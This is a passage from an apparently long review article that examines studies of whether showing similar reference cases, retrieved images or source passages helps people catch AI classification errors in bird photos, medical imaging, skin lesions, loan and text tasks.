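| How the system chose the two cases | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest, trained on labels and human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Nearest, trained on labels only | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random case from each label | 77.5% | 65.9% |
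| AI alone | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The measure of similarity mattered. With butterflies and moths, nearest neighbours from the ordinary classifier were worse than random cases, and with X-rays they were about as good. A designer who takes neighbours straight from a classifier could therefore search an archive and end up with a less useful display than randomly chosen cases would give.

It is less clear why the new model helped so much. Liu and colleagues also showed people two cases with the predicted label, one chosen by each model, and asked which looked more like the image being classified. They chose the new model's case 53% of the time for butterflies and moths and 52% for X-rays, where 50% would mean no preference. A preference this small can't explain the 35-point gain.

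The case from the other label may explain the gap, but the researchers compared those cases only with a simulated user. In that simulation, the new model's choices from the other label were also more similar to the image, which should make the decision harder. The butterfly test also used only 40 images, so the 35-point gap amounts to about 14 images, and a few especially confusing pairs could account for a good part of it.

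Every group in the experiment saw cases, so the results can't show how much the cases helped in total. Even with the best cases, people were 2 points less accurate than the AI on butterflies and moths and 18 points less accurate on X-rays.

When an AI is right 97% of the time, hiding its answer makes people less accurate. The "persuasive" display reveals the answer by pairing the nearest case from the predicted label with the most distant case from the other label. On X-rays, people scored 90.0% with this display, 11 points more than with neutral support. But when the AI is wrong, the display shows the least similar case of the true label, which obscures the right answer.

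Neutral support works worst on borderline cases. If an X-ray lies between normal and pneumonia, the nearest normal case and the nearest pneumonia case may both look almost identical to it, so they don't help the person choose. Liu and colleagues suggest showing more distant cases when this happens, so that the difference between the labels is easier to see.

Neutral support also becomes impractical as the number of labels grows. A user can compare two X-rays easily and 14 with some patience, but not 200 birds. The system would have to shorten the list by selecting the plausible labels, which would make its support no longer neutral.

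### The nearest case from each probable label

PCNN ("probable-class nearest neighbors") takes the classifier's most probable labels and finds the nearest training image for each. In the user study, people saw one image from each of the top five species, along with the AI's answer.

Nguyen and colleagues also use these neighbours to correct the classifier before anyone sees its answer. They train a second network, the comparator, to score from 0 to 1 whether two images show the same species. It learns from pairs of similar images, some from the same species and some from different species that the classifier ranks as probable. When the different-species pairs came from random species instead, which usually look quite different, the corrected classifier was about two points less accurate.

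The system compares the photograph with the nearest image from each of the ten most probable species, then multiplies the comparator's score by the classifier's confidence. The leading candidates for the lazuli bunting are as follows.

| Candidate | Classifier's confidence | Comparator's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue grosbeak | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
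| Lazuli bunting | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The right answer moves from third place to first. Across the whole bird collection, this procedure raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%. It also removes some of the errors that a comparison exposes most easily, so the remaining errors may be harder for people to catch.

The user study tested people on these remaining errors. Sixty volunteers from the researchers' university each judged 30 of the corrected classifier's labels, about half of which were wrong. Thirty-three volunteers saw five images from the predicted species, and the other 27 saw one image from each of the five most probable species. The last column of the table, which isn't in the paper, estimates how often people would judge a label correctly if the AI were right 88.6% of the time and they accepted right and wrong labels at the same rates as in the study.

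| Images shown | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Accuracy in the test | Accuracy at the real error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 91.0% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 83.2% |
| One from each of five species | 79.8% | 50.7% | 64.6% | 76.3% |

Seeing several species made people 27 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong label, but also 11 points less likely to accept a right one. At these rates, showing several species improves people's judgements only if the AI is right less than about 71% of the time. At the AI's real accuracy, both groups would have done better by accepting every label.

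Even so, this result is more encouraging than the one for boxes around matching patches, which seemed to make people more suspicious without making them better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Here, d′, which measures that ability, rose from about 0.58 to 0.82. If the people who saw several species had accepted right labels as often as the other group, this would correspond to rejecting about 30% of the wrong ones instead of 22%. Telling users how rarely the AI is wrong might make them less suspicious, but the study didn't test this.

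People only had to say whether the label was right, so the study also didn't measure how well the display helps them find the right species when the label is wrong, which may be its main advantage. The right species is among ResNet-50's top five for 97.5% of the bird photographs. It is also there for about 82% of the photographs ResNet-50 gets wrong, so a user who rejects a wrong label would usually have the right answer on the screen. Showing only two candidates would include the right answer for only about half of the errors.

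Users may like contrasting cases less. In a drawing game with 1,150 participants, an AI tried to recognise each sketch, then showed some players drawings of the object they had meant to draw and others similar drawings of different objects, such as pears when they had drawn an avocado. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), only examples of the same object improved people's understanding of the system and opinion of its ability, and only when the AI had failed to recognise the sketch. *EUCA* (2021) adds that examples of other objects could confuse people and exposed the AI's limitations.

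These results measure people's impressions of the AI, not whether they caught its mistakes. One purpose of a check is to expose the AI's limitations.

Showing typical cases from each of the probable labels, instead of the nearest cases, may be the most promising display, but nobody has tested it. The digit study suggests that typical cases make a wrong label easier to notice, and the bird study suggests that alternatives help people tell right labels from wrong ones. For the photograph of the bunting, the user would see a typical male of each candidate species, and only the lazuli bunting would have the orange breast and white belly.

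### What the archive needs

All four choices depend on the archive's labels being correct. In *Mind the gap*, a review of image search in radiology, Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) write that each case needs documented follow-up and a reliable diagnosis, ideally confirmed by tissue examination, microbiology, genetic testing or another accepted standard. Without these, they warn, even the most similar-looking case can mislead.

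Wrong labels do the most damage when the system searches for films similar to the patient's. Suppose an archive has 1,000 films labelled "pneumothorax", but 30 of them actually show only an effusion. Four films drawn at random will include at least one of the 30 about 11% of the time. But if the AI mistakes a patient's effusion for a pneumothorax and the system looks for the most similar films with that label, the closest matches are likely to be among the 30. The doctor could then see four effusions, all labelled "pneumothorax" and all very similar to the patient's film.

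Experts disagree about which cases are similar, even when the labels are perfect. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, Choe, Choi and colleagues (2024) built a search system for chest CT scans of people with obstructive lung disease. It compares scans by measurements of emphysema (destroyed lung tissue), airway walls and small blood vessels. For each of 50 scans, the system retrieved the five most similar from an archive of 600, and two experienced radiologists independently rated the results on a five-point scale.

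One radiologist gave 53.2% of the retrieved scans a score of 4 or 5, meaning that at least two features were similar, and the other gave 76.4% such a score. Their agreement was only moderate, even though both had written criteria for each score. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. If two specialists disagree this much, a case that looks like a good match to the designer may not look like one to the user.

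The archive also contained an earlier scan of each of the 50 patients, taken about three years before and showing no visible change. The system put this scan first for only 20 of the 50 patients and left it out of the top five for about a third. When it found the scan, the radiologists were rating the similarity of two scans of the same patient, so the scores for scans of other people may have been lower.

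Which cases count as similar also depends on the purpose. Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology*, point out that the image that looks most similar may not be the closest match in disease or severity. Spada and colleagues note that a radiologist making a diagnosis cares about a lesion's shape and confirmed cause, while one monitoring treatment cares about how the lesion changes over time. They know of no system that lets the user say which kind of similarity matters for a given case.

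One way to get closer to clinical similarity is to learn it from doctors' own comparisons. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (Shmueli, Bressem and Hope, 2026) uses the fact that doctors who publish a case report often cite earlier reports of similar patients. Language models read both reports, work out why one cites the other, and answer questions about what the two patients have in common. The method then pairs images whose captions describe the same type of scan, body part and type of abnormality, which produced 86,144 pairs. Two experts reviewed a sample, judged the large majority to match, and found none that differed in diagnosis.

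The language models don't process the images, so the pairs don't depend on how any image model measures similarity. Training a search model on these pairs improved its results in every category tested. In an example chosen for illustration, a matching image of an aneurysm in the artery to the spleen rose from 29th place to first among 7,844 candidates.

Someone would still need to choose which of these pairs to use as reference cases. Two images can match even if they differ in severity, angle or side of the body, so they may not look alike to a user. Doctors also tend to publish rare or atypical cases, so the collection is useful for an unusual disease but a poor source of typical examples.

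Rare diseases also raise a privacy problem, because the search returns images of real patients. Spada and colleagues warn that a rare finding or unusual anatomical feature can help identify a patient even after the hospital has removed the name. They also report that no commercial system of this kind exists for clinical radiology, partly because there are no suitable archives with verified diagnoses.

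An archive may not need to be very large. When Nguyen and colleagues cut theirs from 30 photographs per species to 10, the corrected classifier's accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 88.2%. Diseases may vary more than birds, and this result is about the AI's accuracy rather than the user's. But it suggests that a hospital with limited time might do better to confirm the diagnoses in a small archive than to add thousands of unverified cases.

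## What happens when similar cases are shown without an AI verdict?

In content-based image retrieval, a doctor searches an archive with the patient's image and gets back similar cases with their diagnoses, but no AI verdict. In most studies, people diagnosed more cases correctly with such a tool, and in some their accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points. But the improvement may not have come from comparing images. If five of the six closest lesions are labelled "melanoma", the user can guess the AI's verdict and copy it. In one large experiment, people saw the same number of cases from every diagnosis, so there was no majority to copy, and the similar images didn't make them more accurate.

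Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *AI co-pilot*, tested a typical tool, which Siemens developed for CT scans of the lungs. A search has four steps:

1. The radiologist draws an outline around an abnormal region on one slice of the scan.
2. A neural network compares it with 13,658 regions that an expert had marked on the scans of 621 patients, who had 69 different lung diseases.
3. The screen shows the eight diseases with the most similar regions, along with the matching images.
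4. The radiologist can open any disease to see more images and a textbook entry, and then decides on a diagnosis.

The search depends on what the radiologist outlines, so a radiologist who overlooks the important region can't search for it.

### What the reader studies found

Most of the studies used CT scans of interstitial lung disease, a family of more than 200 disorders that can look alike on a scan. *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues, 2021) and *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) also tested the Siemens tool. Both describe it as commercially available, although Spada and colleagues write that no commercial system exists for clinical radiology. *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis* (Choe, Hwang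 and colleagues, 2022) tested a system that shows the three most similar scans. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) tested one that shows the six most similar images of skin lesions. In all five studies, people read the same set of images first without the tool and later with it.

In two other studies, each radiologist read one set of cases with the tool and a different set without it, and could use books and websites for both. *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022) used CT scans of diffuse lung disease, and *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used MRI scans of the eye and eye socket.

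| Study | Readers | Cases each | Same cases read again | Correct without tool | Correct with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gassner and colleagues | 1 dermatologist, 8 residents | 100 | After 1 day | 62.2% | 84.9% |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 students | 50 | After 2 months | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 residents | 50 | After 2 months | 60.7% | 93.3% |
| Choe and colleagues | 8 of varying experience | 80 | After 2 weeks | 46.1% | 60.9% |
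| Haubold and colleagues | 5 residents | 50 | After 3 months or more | 18.4% | 33.6% |
| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 residents | 14 | After 6 weeks | 35.7% | 46.4% |
| Rumberger and colleagues | 36 radiologists | 8 | No | 63.2% | 73.6% |
| Röhrich and colleagues | 8 radiologists | 54 | No | 44.9% | 46.7% |

The students in Pogarell and colleagues' study improved the most. Their individual scores rose from 18%, 28% and 44% to 84%, 82% and 90%, so with the tool they did better than residents without it. But similar images were only part of the help, because the tool also included a textbook and let students filter the results by features such as smoking or infection.

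The tool also gave the students a list of possible answers. In both rounds they had to type a diagnosis, and the researchers had chosen only patients whose diseases were in the tool's archive. Without the tool, a student had to think of Swyer-James syndrome unprompted. With it, the name could appear on the screen. (An answer counted as correct if any of up to three diagnoses was right, but this leniency explains little. A stricter score that penalized extra diagnoses rose just as much, from 26.0% to 81.3%.)

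Haubold and colleagues removed part of this advantage by having residents choose from a fixed list of 85 diseases in both rounds. Accuracy still rose by 15 points with the tool, but the tool again included a textbook, and residents working without the tool could not look anything up. Haubold and colleagues concede that they can't say whether the tool helps more than some well-written books would.

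Another weakness is that participants read the same cases twice, always with the tool the second time, so practice may have improved their scores. To test this, Haubold and colleagues had three of the residents read the cases again a year later, first without the tool and then with it on the same day. Their scores didn't rise significantly without the tool, but they did when the residents got it back, so practice probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

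The two studies without repeated cases found smaller improvements. Rumberger and colleagues' study is the best test of whether retrieval adds anything to the references radiologists already use. Having the tool available raised accuracy by 10 points, or 15 more correct answers out of 144, which was barely significant (p = 0.049). Average accuracy rose on 21 of the 48 cases and fell on nine. On three of those nine, two of three radiologists were right without the tool and none of three with it. Groups of three are too small to show that the tool caused any one of these drops, but similar cases with the wrong diagnosis could well mislead a radiologist who would otherwise have been right.

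Two of the published headline results are larger than those in the table. Böttcher and colleagues report an increase from 35.7% to 53.6%, but the two figures come from different sets of 14 patients. On the same patients, the two residents read 10 of 28 correctly without the tool and 13 with it, and one resident accounted for all three extra correct readings. An expert also used the tool but never read the scans without it.

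Röhrich and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 34.7% to 42.2% with the tool, but these figures cover only readings in which the radiologist looked something up. Over all readings, accuracy rose by less than two points. Radiologists looked something up in 95 of 216 readings without the tool, presumably the harder ones, and in 154 of 214 with it, which probably included easier cases. Adding easier cases would raise average accuracy for readings with a lookup even if the tool had no effect. It would also raise the average for readings without a lookup, because the cases that moved were probably among the hardest in that group. That average did rise, from 52.9% to 58.3%.

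Retrieval may also help pathologists diagnose from microscope slides. In *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025), four pathologists diagnosed slides first unaided and then with the five most similar slides from an archive. Their mean accuracy rose from 51% to 81%, though the effect varied by task and pathologist. Their confidence rose on every task.

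### How much time does it take?

Whether retrieval slows radiologists down depends on what they would otherwise do. In the study by Haubold and colleagues, residents could not look anything up in the first round, and they took 22% longer per case with the tool (251 seconds versus 206). The difference shrank to 7% in the second half of the cases, as they got used to the tool.

When radiologists could use other references anyway, retrieval added little or no time. In Rumberger and colleagues' study, the average reading took 260 seconds without the tool and 257 with it. In Röhrich and colleagues' study, the average fell from 279 seconds to 222, even though radiologists looked things up more often. The published 31% reduction comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the reader and for whether they looked anything up. But the readings with the tool took place 9 to 15 months after those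 without it, so experience may explain some of the saving.

Böttcher and colleagues timed reading and research separately. With the tool, the median time the residents spent on research, including searches with the tool, rose from 31 to 81 seconds. The time they spent reading the scan fell from 104 to 54 seconds, and total time didn't change significantly. They may have read the scans faster because they had seen them six weeks earlier. They may also have studied them less closely because they expected the tool to help, which would be a drawback that the total time doesn't reflect.

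### The labels as a vote

In Gassner and colleagues' study, each of the six similar images had a colored border showing its diagnosis. A reader could compare the images, or just count the borders of each color. Choosing the most common diagnosis among the six would have been right 89.2% of the time, compared with 84.9% for the readers.

The kNN classifier in the bird experiments also reached its answers by counting the labels. Six labelled neighbours therefore show the reader a classifier's answer and a rough confidence score, such as five votes out of six. The Siemens lung tool groups its results by disease, so there is no simple majority, but it lists the most similar disease first, which can also serve as a recommendation.

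Seven of the nine readers scored lower than the vote on their own images, so they would have done better to copy it every time. The two who beat it were also the two most accurate without help. The dermatologist rose from 85% to 92%, compared with 89% for the vote, and one resident rose from 80% to 96%, compared with 92% for the vote. Copying alone can't beat the vote, so these two must have added something, but it may have been what they already knew about skin lesions. Their leads were also only three and four images.

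With the tool, readers corrected 224 wrong answers and changed only 20 right answers to wrong ones. Gassner and colleagues take this as an important sign that the tool doesn't lead people into confident mistakes. But a reader who only copied the vote would also have corrected many errors and introduced few, because the vote was right about nine times out of ten. Of the 20 right answers that readers gave up, 12 changed to the diagnosis with the most votes.

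The labels may also have taught readers how common each diagnosis was. Almost 80% of the images showed ordinary moles, so a person who called every image a mole would have scored far higher than the readers did without help. Readers mistook moles for melanomas 144 times at first and 65 times with the tool. Seeing many images labelled as moles could have made them less quick to suspect melanoma. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also missed fewer melanomas with the tool (14 out of 64, down from 21).

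In one case from Choe and colleagues' study, all three similar scans shown to readers had the same diagnosis, nonspecific interstitial pneumonia, according to AuntMinnie's *Image search engine boosts chest CT diagnostic accuracy*. Four of the eight readers changed their original diagnosis to this one, which was correct. It is hard to tell whether they recognized the same pattern in the patient's scan and the three similar ones or just copied the diagnosis.

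Choe and colleagues also found that readers agreed with each other more after seeing the similar scans, with kappa rising from 0.32 to 0.47. People who copy the same labels will also agree more, although researchers often present greater agreement as a benefit of retrieval. These readers can't have copied consistently, because according to Böttcher and colleagues, the system's results matched the patient's disease 80% of the time, while the readers were right only 60.9% of the time.

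In Röhrich and colleagues' study, the cases in the tool's archive were labelled with visible patterns, such as honeycombing, instead of diagnoses. The radiologists got similar scans and a list of diseases that can cause the pattern, but no count of the similar cases' diagnoses to copy, and their accuracy hardly changed. We would expect this result if diagnostic labels caused most of the gains in other studies. However, the radiologists could use their normal references even without the tool, which left less room for improvement.

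### Similar images without a majority

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, ran a much larger experiment that removed the vote. They recruited 302 people online, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to sort skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Each batch had 28 lesions, four of each diagnosis. People diagnosed each lesion alone and then again with one of four kinds of help:

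- the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses;
- the AI's probability that the lesion was malignant;
- similar images with known diagnoses;
- the share of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis.

Readers saw 28 similar images, the four closest from each of the seven diagnoses. Counting the images for each diagnosis therefore gave no information, and readers had to judge which group looked most like the lesion.

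With the AI's seven probabilities, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. With the similar images, it didn't improve, even though the same neural network had produced both. The human raters' votes did help. People therefore gained from seeing how support was divided among the seven diagnoses, whether the numbers came from an AI or from other people, and didn't gain from images that left this for them to work out. (Even with the AI's probabilities, they were only about as accurate as the AI itself, which averaged 77.7% across the seven diagnoses.)

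This fits the idea that readers in other studies were copying labels. The contrast with Gassner and colleagues' result is striking because both teams used the same collection of skin images and the same seven diagnoses. Gassner and colleagues suggest that earlier retrieval tools may have done worse because users couldn't see how they worked. But they used saliency maps only to improve their search and never showed them to readers, so greater transparency can't explain their result. More accurate retrieval might explain it, since their method raised the share of closest images with the right diagnosis from 77% to 84%, averaged over the seven diagnoses.

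Most people seem to have made little use of the similar images, so the experiment doesn't show that comparing images is useless. The site was designed mainly for phones, where 28 images are small, and people had to enlarge them to see details. They enlarged few, and fewer as the test went on. Using the images also slowed people down. An answer took 16.5 seconds on average with similar images, 4.6 with the AI's probabilities and 5.6 with no help. A display with fewer images might have worked better, and Tschandl and colleagues recommend testing other layouts.

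Skin-lesion models have also improved since then. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) describes a study in which a newer model got 72.2% of diagnoses right and a first-generation network got 56.7%. A newer model might find more useful matches, but its probabilities would probably be more accurate too, so it isn't obvious that similar images would help as much as the probabilities.

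### How to tell copying from comparing

An experiment could separate the two by showing each group a different part of the display. If the usual version shows the six nearest cases with their labels, the other groups could see one of the following.

| Display | If readers mostly copy | If readers mostly compare |
|---|---|---|
| The six labels without the images | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls |
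| The same six labels on less similar images | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls |
| Two cases from each of three likely diagnoses, in random order | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays about the same |

The group that sees only labels matters most, because if its members do as well as people who also see the images, the images aren't contributing to accuracy. The display with three likely diagnoses would repeat Tschandl and colleagues' test with six images, which people could realistically study on a small screen, instead of 28.

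The experiment would also need many test cases in which the majority vote of the retrieved cases is wrong but at least one retrieved case has the right diagnosis. A reader who always copies the majority would get all of these wrong, while a reader who compares the cases would get some right. Gassner and colleagues' readers each saw only about 10 images on which the vote was wrong, too few to measure this difference well.

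Researchers could create more such cases deliberately, as Tschandl and colleagues did with the AI's probabilities. In a follow-up with 155 people, they altered some of the probabilities to favor a random wrong diagnosis. The median change in accuracy was a gain of 9.5% with the unaltered probabilities and a loss of 6.3% with the altered ones, which made even experts do worse. If retrieved labels work as hidden advice, a misleading set of neighbours should lower accuracy similarly.

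Each reader should also give a diagnosis before the search. The researchers could then count how often readers abandon a right answer for a wrong majority, and how often they keep a wrong answer when the majority is right. These counts measure over-reliance and under-reliance, with the majority vote in place of the AI's answer. A retrieval study that doesn't record the vote can't measure either one, because the AI gave no explicit answer to compare with the readers' diagnoses.

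If readers do just as well with only the labels, a hospital could replace the images with a line such as "five of the six closest cases were melanomas". The line would be quicker to read, and doctors would easily recognize it as advice from a machine.

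## Does the method carry over to tables and text?

Reference cases have a mixed record with tables and text. In the experiment where they helped most, the display also showed whether the AI had been right about each past case, and people seem to have learned more from that than from the cases' resemblance to the new one. For text, it is often better to check an answer against a passage from the source that states the fact in question. In one comparison, people who saw such passages rejected about twice as many of an AI's wrong answers as people who read a language model's explanation.

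### Similar reviews, biographies and loan applicants

Most of the experiments with similar cases date from 2018 to 2023 and used simple models. The accuracy of those models is a poor guide to the accuracy of current AI, but the experiments show how people use the cases.

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, the study of deceptive reviews mentioned earlier, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from ones that other workers had made up. Some participants also saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive review from the AI's training data. Each group had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

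| What workers saw with the review | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and a heatmap of influential words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Workers who saw similar reviews alongside the AI's advice were almost eight points more accurate than those who saw the advice alone. But the AI was right 87% of the time, so workers could have gained that much just by following it more often. Someone who follows this AI on a random 66% of reviews and contradicts it on the rest scores about 62%, and following it on a random 77% raises the score to about 70%.

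Workers who saw the similar reviews didn't follow the AI significantly more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Based on the published averages, workers who saw the heatmap followed about 79% of the AI's right labels and 74% of its wrong ones. Even a heatmap of randomly chosen words made people follow the AI more often.

Another group saw the two similar reviews without the AI's label. Liu and colleagues later tested this neutral support on butterflies and X-rays, but with reviews it didn't raise accuracy significantly above the unaided level. These workers also took the longest, averaging 14.4 minutes for the whole session, compared with 8.3 minutes for workers who saw the label and the AI's accuracy.

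*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result from a much smaller study, with 26 participants. Half of them judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options.

Participants answered 16 questions alone, then again with the AI's help. For eight questions, they saw which features had influenced the AI. For the other eight, they saw the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The AI was right on ten of the 16. The table below uses the paper's counts of individual decisions.

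| Help shown | Income: AI right | Income: AI wrong | Income: all | Biographies: AI right | Biographies: AI wrong | Biographies: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 41% | 61% | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| AI's answer and features | 86% | 18% | 61% | 89% | 23% | 64% |
| AI's answer and two past cases | 91% | 38% | 71% | 85% | 49% | 71% |

Both displays helped when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people who saw features did much worse than they had without the AI, while people who saw past cases did about as well as they had without it. People who saw past cases scored 71% on both tasks, compared with 62.5% for the AI alone, so on this test people and the AI did better together than either did alone.

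The researchers had deliberately included extra AI errors, however. On ordinary data, the AI was 80.8% accurate on income and 75.4% on biographies. If people stayed as accurate as they were in the experiment, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, they would score 80.7% and 75.8% with past cases, so their advantage over the AI would practically disappear. They would still do better than with features, where they would score about 73% on both tasks.

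The study has other weaknesses. No participant saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the past cases may have helped no more than the answer alone would have. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and all had already answered the same questions once. They also had to think aloud while using the AI, which may have made them study the cases more closely.

### Seeing where the AI has failed before

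Chen and colleagues' counts suggest that the AI's record on the two past cases mattered more than how similar they were. The AI had been wrong about both past cases in 23 of the 78 decisions where its current answer was wrong, and in none of the 130 where its current answer was right. People answered correctly in 20 of those 23 decisions, but in only 14 of the other 55, where the AI had got at least one past case right.

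This record helped even when the AI's answer and the one a person first gave alone were both wrong. People then ended up with the right answer 10 times out of 40 with past cases and three times out of 47 with features. Showing a reference case only when the person and the AI disagree, as Xu and colleagues proposed for clinicians, would miss the times when both made the same mistake.

Software may be able to act on a warning like this without a person. In 13 decisions on the income task, the AI had been wrong about both past cases, and its current answer was wrong in all 13. The task had only two possible answers, so software could have switched to the other one automatically. Thirteen decisions are too few to justify such a rule, but a designer should test it before asking people to spot and correct these errors themselves.

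Wang and Yin (*Are Explanations Helpful?*, 2021) tested nearest neighbours and other explanations on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and what kind of forest covers a piece of land. According to Chen and colleagues, the neighbours did no better than explanations based on features. But Wang and Yin showed users only past cases that the AI had got right, always one from the class it was now predicting and one from another class, so users could never see the AI fail on a similar case. Chen and colleagues also suspect that choosing cases this way made some of them less similar to the one being decided.

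*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 288 people accepted or rejected loan applications. One group saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. A second group also saw the three most similar applicants in the training data, with differing values highlighted. Four more groups had no AI or saw other kinds of explanation.

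Showing the similar applicants had no measurable effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the AI. The display included the AI's prediction for each of them but not the true outcome, so they weren't reference cases in the strict sense. If the AI would also accept three similar applicants, that shows it is consistent, but not whether accepting such people is right.

Everyone did badly at this task. In the five groups that had the AI's help, people were right about 70% of the time when the AI was right and 23% of the time when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 52%, barely better than chance and about 10 points below the AI's on the same loans. They accepted wrong answers most often when the AI was confident. Cau and Spano also describe a stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues (2023), in which examples led to more over-reliance than features or rules when the AI was confident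 but wrong.

Asking users which display they prefer wouldn't have revealed much of this. In the study of incomes and biographies, 11 people preferred features and 10 preferred past cases, but seven of the 11 who preferred features had done better with past cases. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, had already warned against relying on such opinions after an experiment with images of food. They also warned against proxy tasks, in which people predict the AI's answer instead of making the decision themselves. Someone can learn to predict all of an AI's answers, including the wrong ones, without getting better at noticing which are wrong.

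In the food experiment, people who saw the AI's answer made more accurate nutrition judgments than people who didn't, whether or not they also saw an explanation. Judging food is more like judging the bird and skin photographs than judging a loan application, because a person can compare two plates at a glance.

### Why resemblance is weaker evidence in a table

A table often leaves out whatever decides the outcome. An X-ray of a collapsed lung usually shows the collapse, but a loan application can't show that the applicant will lose their job next year. Two applicants can match on every recorded attribute, yet one may repay and the other default. A past case with a confirmed outcome is therefore only one example from a group of similar people whose outcomes vary.

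In the study of incomes and biographies, the nearest neighbours were weak evidence. Copying the nearest neighbour's true answer would have been right 63% of the time on income, where guessing is right 50% of the time, and 60% of the time on biographies. The extra AI errors in the test may have lowered these figures, since cases that are hard for the AI may also have misleading neighbours. At these rates, people couldn't have reached 71% just by copying the nearest case, as they might have done in some of the image-retrieval studies.

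Users also have to work out which differences matter. A loan application in Cau and Spano's experiment had 11 attributes, so comparing it with three others meant reading 44 values. Highlighting the differences saves some reading, but it emphasizes trivial and decisive differences equally. Cau and Spano expected that people might skip the comparison and go with what the AI had predicted for most of the similar applicants.

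Participants in Chen and colleagues' study disagreed about what made two people similar. One compared working hours and education. Another rejected a match because, at that person's age, the difference between an associate's and a bachelor's degree could matter. Some also assumed details that weren't in the table, such as a particular kind of engineer when it listed only "engineer".

The same difficulty arises when a computer measures similarity. A common measure is Euclidean distance, after turning each category into a set of zeros and ones. Any mismatch in a category then adds 2 to the squared distance, whether two people differ in occupation or in place of birth. Without rescaling, a two-year difference in age adds 4, twice as much as the difference between a surgeon and a cleaner. Cau and Spano rescaled the numbers, which stops attributes with large numbers from dominating but doesn't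 identify which attributes matter for the decision.

In text, the most noticeable similarities may have nothing to do with the label. Two hotel reviews can look alike because both complain about the room service, even if one is real and the other invented. Lai and Tan note that deceptive reviews tend to say less about the layout of a place and use less concrete language. A reader who compares what the reviews say will miss these differences in style.

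Similar texts can still teach people what to look for. In the biography task, the AI labelled one person a teacher, but a participant noticed that this person and the people in both similar biographies had links to "sophisticated" art venues. The other two were professors, so the participant correctly rejected the AI's answer. Chen and colleagues saw people pick up new clues like this more often from biographies than from tables.

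### Checking a statement against its source

Many AI answers about text are claims about what a document says, and a passage from the document can confirm or refute them directly. Suppose an AI reads an article about protecting the capercaillie, a threatened bird, and reports that the study took place in Alberta, Canada. A similar past case might be another capercaillie study in Scotland. This makes Alberta less likely, but the two studies could easily have taken place in different countries. A sentence in the article that places its study in Scotland would show that the AI is wrong and give the right answer.

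A reference case only resembles the case at hand, so the user has to judge how close the resemblance is and how much it proves. With a passage that states the fact, the user just needs to read it, because it is about the case at hand. Such a passage is much closer to Fok and Weld's example of a path drawn through a maze, which a person can check by following it.

A search of a large archive will usually find a lookalike that seems to support a wrong label, but a search of the article won't find a sentence that places the study in Alberta. Searching the open web is less safe than searching the article, because it may well turn up a page that repeats a false claim.

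A search for passages may miss the sentence that matters, or return it without the context that changes its meaning. The source may also be wrong. A designer can't look up in any document whether a loan applicant will repay, so for predictions like that they have to use past cases with known outcomes.

Si and colleagues (2023) compared retrieved passages with a language model's explanations as aids for people checking factual claims. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that retrieval avoided over-reliance. The explanations let people check claims quickly, but made them more likely to accept a false claim when the explanation supported it. Explanations that gave the case for and against a claim reduced over-reliance but made people reject more true claims.

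### Full documents, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, the study of science news articles mentioned earlier. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers each, about 30% of them wrong, on details such as where a study took place and what it found. Each person had one of three aids:

- the full article as a PDF;
- the three paragraphs that best matched the question and the AI's answer, according to BM25, a standard search formula that scores text by the words it shares with a query;
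- an explanation of the answer by a language model, without the article.

The middle two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The paper doesn't include these columns.

| Aid | Judged correctly | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 91% | 74% | 45.8 |
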